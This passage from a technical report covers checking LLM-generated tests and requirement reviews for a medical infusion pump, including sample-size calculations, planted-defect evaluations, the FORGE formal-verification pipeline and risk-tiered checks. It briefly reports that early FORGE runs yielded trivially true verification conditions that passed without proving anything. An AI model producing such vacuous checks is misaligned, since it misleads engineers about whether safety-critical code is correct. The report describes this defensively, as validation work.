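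Qualified engineers will probably resist a model's errors better than online workers do, but not completely. The best-supported precaution is to have engineers commit to an answer before they see the model's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who had to do this relied less on AI.

Siddique (2026) uses a mathematical model in *The Competence Shadow* to make a similar argument about hazard analysis. He assumes that an analyst working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and an AI system finds 65%. In the model, the two together find 68% if the analyst starts from the AI's list, and 90% if the analyst works first and the AI then looks for gaps.

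Siddique chose these parameters for illustration and did not measure them. His calculation cuts the analyst's time by 40% in the first case and not at all in the second. With the same cut in both, the second figure falls to about 67%, and the advantage disappears. The calculation is therefore weak evidence for having the analyst work first, but it shows that a team could lose the benefit if managers shorten the schedule because an LLM is involved.

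New reviewers may also need practice without a model. In the experiment by Broccia and colleagues, students who first inspected requirements on their own improved by about 12 points in the second session, while those who started with ChatGPT improved by about 7.

### How large a sample supports a low error rate?

Reading every test takes a lot of time, so a team may want to check a random sample and accept the rest if it finds no errors. As when validating a model, the team can rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence if the chance of n correct tests in a row is at most 5%:

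(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

For p = 1%, this gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 tests without an error. For p = 0.1%, it gives 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995. If the team wants to allow one error, it needs 473 tests for the 1% claim, and it has to choose that rule before it starts. Otherwise it could keep adding tests until the result supported the claim.

The formula holds only if the checker never misses a wrong test. A checker who catches 80% of wrong tests would have to find none in a sample of 373 to support the 1% claim, and one who catches 49% would need a sample of 610.

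Three more assumptions have to hold:

- **The sample is random.** The first 299 tests in the file might all concern the start-up screen.
- **Errors are independent.** Tests of the same requirement can share a misreading, so a team can draw requirements at random and check all the tests of each, with n counting requirements instead of tests.
- **The model and the task stay the same.** A result for simple alarm rules doesn't carry over to dose calculations, a new prompt or an updated model.

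Even if all of this holds, a low average error rate does not ensure that the tests of a critical requirement are correct. If four of the 1,000 pump tests are still wrong after review, a sample of 299 will miss all four about 24% of the time. The team would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of its tests are wrong, but one of the four could be the only test at exactly 80 kPa. The sample has a 70% chance of leaving out any particular test. The team should therefore check every test of the alarm and sample only where a wrong test could do little harm.

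### Checks for a story assessment

Nobody can run a story rating to see whether it fails, so the checks are different:

| Check | An error it can catch in the pump project | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the model the hazard list and related stories | Approval of a story that conflicts with the silence button | Only proposed |
| 2. Have engineers rate the story before they see the model's rating | "High" passing as testable because the model accepted it | Tested in other fields |
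| 3. Plant defective stories among sound ones | A model that approves too much | Tested on other kinds of documents |
| 4. Read approved stories as well as flagged ones | A vague story that the model let through | Only proposed |
| 5. Trace every hazard to a requirement | Air in the line, which no story mentions | Established safety practice, but not tested as a check on models |
| 6. Approve every detail the model adds | "High" rewritten as 120 kPa | Only proposed |
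| 7. Record the model version, rating guide and prompt | Ratings that shift after someone edits the guide | Only proposed |

The third check measures false approvals directly, and *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) offers a template. In that study, an AI agent planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents: three missing decisions, three conflicts with requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation, and three defects visible in the document itself. Every review method then received the same documents, so any difference in the results came from the method.

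For the pump, the word "high" would be a visible defect, a new story that silences all alarms would be a conflict, and an alarm story with "air is detected" removed would be an omission. The model can find the conflict only if it also has the requirement that the new story conflicts with, so a team that tests the model on single stories needs another check for conflicts.

The sampling formula also applies here. If the model flags all 59 planted defects, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar defects. Stories that the team's reviewers once rejected are better test material than obvious mistakes, which would make the model look more reliable than it is. The team should also count how many sound stories the model flags, because a model that flags everything would pass this test.

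The same test can measure human reviewers. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) planted defects in requirements for web applications. Reviewers using its structured method found 60% of them, compared with 40% for those using an existing method. The gap was largest for omissions, at 92% compared with 32%. This suggests that a good procedure can help people notice what is missing, such as the air alarm. Reviewers using the structured method still found fewer than half of the ambiguous statements and incorrect facts.

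### Where proof can replace tests

A test shows what the pump does at one pressure, such as 80 kPa, while a proof can cover every pressure. Engineers can prove properties of a program mathematically, or use model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a model of the program can reach. The main safety standards recognise such formal methods as evidence.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine both with a language model in a system called FORGE:

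1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a program from a list of requirements, using a restricted form of the Java language.
2. Conventional software turns the code into formal models.
3. Three verifiers check the models. Dafny checks conditions that must hold before and after each step. FDR4 looks for deadlocks, in which the program can no longer respond to anything, and for endless internal loops. Isabelle proves, among other things, that the program can always continue.
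4. If a check fails, FORGE sends the model a description of the problem and how to fix it.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on controllers for two ground robots and an underwater vehicle, each with 221 to 618 lines of code. All 15 runs passed every check after two or three rounds, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback passed. When the researchers hid the verifiers' results but kept the other feedback, all 15 final programs failed at least one verifier, so the verifiers found problems that ordinary checks had missed.

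A verifier can also accept a condition without proving anything, because the condition is always true. Early versions of FORGE produced such conditions, and Wei and colleagues then added a separate check for them.

FORGE's more serious limitation is that it derives Dafny's conditions from the generated code. If the pump program had the "more than 80" fault, the condition would probably also contain "more than 80", and the proof would succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their trace check finds requirements that no code implements but misses code that implements a requirement incorrectly.

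To expose the fault, an engineer has to write the property from the requirement: the alarm is on whenever there is air in the line, or the pump is running and the pressure is 80 kPa or more. The proof would then fail at exactly 80 kPa. Once the code is correct, a proof of this property could replace many tests of the alarm's logic. The team would still have to test the sensor, the loudspeaker and the response time on a real pump. The proof would also succeed if the requirement wrongly specified 120 kPa and the code matched it.

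Wei and colleagues present FORGE's output as evidence for an engineer to review, not as certification. They list requirements validation, tool qualification and independence among the things still missing. They also have not shown that the formal models always have the same meaning as the Java code.

### Matching the checks to the risk

A team cannot apply every check to every output with equal care. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) propose choosing checks by two factors, the model's autonomy and the impact of an error. Autonomy runs from 0, where the model only improves a person's work, to 3, where the team uses its output without oversight. Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how much harm an error could do. Together they give four risk levels, from minimal to high. Minimal risk needs only normal quality management and a plausibility check,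 while high risk requires comprehensive validation and a fallback.

This is a reasonable start, but the examples are too general for a pump team. Otten and colleagues give test case derivation as an example of medium risk and a requirement consistency check as an example of low risk. A wrong test of the blocked-line alarm could hide a fatal fault, and so could a consistency check that misses the alarm's conflict with the silence button. The team would have to rate each use by the hazard that the requirement addresses.

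Tan's framework, which determines separately for each task whether the model needs qualification, fits this better. DO-178C and ISO 26262 also require more evidence when the possible harm is greater, but they do not address how a model's answer affects the person checking it.

Siddique concentrates on that effect, arguing that two hazard analyses can look identical on paper even though engineers thought one through and merely accepted the other from a model. He wants assessors to ask whether the engineers or the AI worked first on each activity, and how much of the result came from the AI. A pump team could answer these questions easily if it recorded the order of work along with the model version and the prompt.

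*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) adds a checklist of 12 ways to rely too much on agents that write, run and update tests. These include accepting an expected result that has weak support, trusting a summary without looking at the skipped tests, and assuming that updated tests still check what the old ones did.

None of these three proposals comes with data on whether it reduces errors. Until someone tests them, a pump team could set its rules by hazard:

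| Generated test | Possible harm | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| Screen brightness | A nurse has to adjust it | Run it, confirm the trace, and review a random sample |
| Low-battery warning | Treatment stops unexpectedly | Review every test, and measure coverage |
| Alarm for a blocked line or air | Serious injury or death | All eight checks on every test, with expected results written down first, and a proof of the alarm logic where possible |
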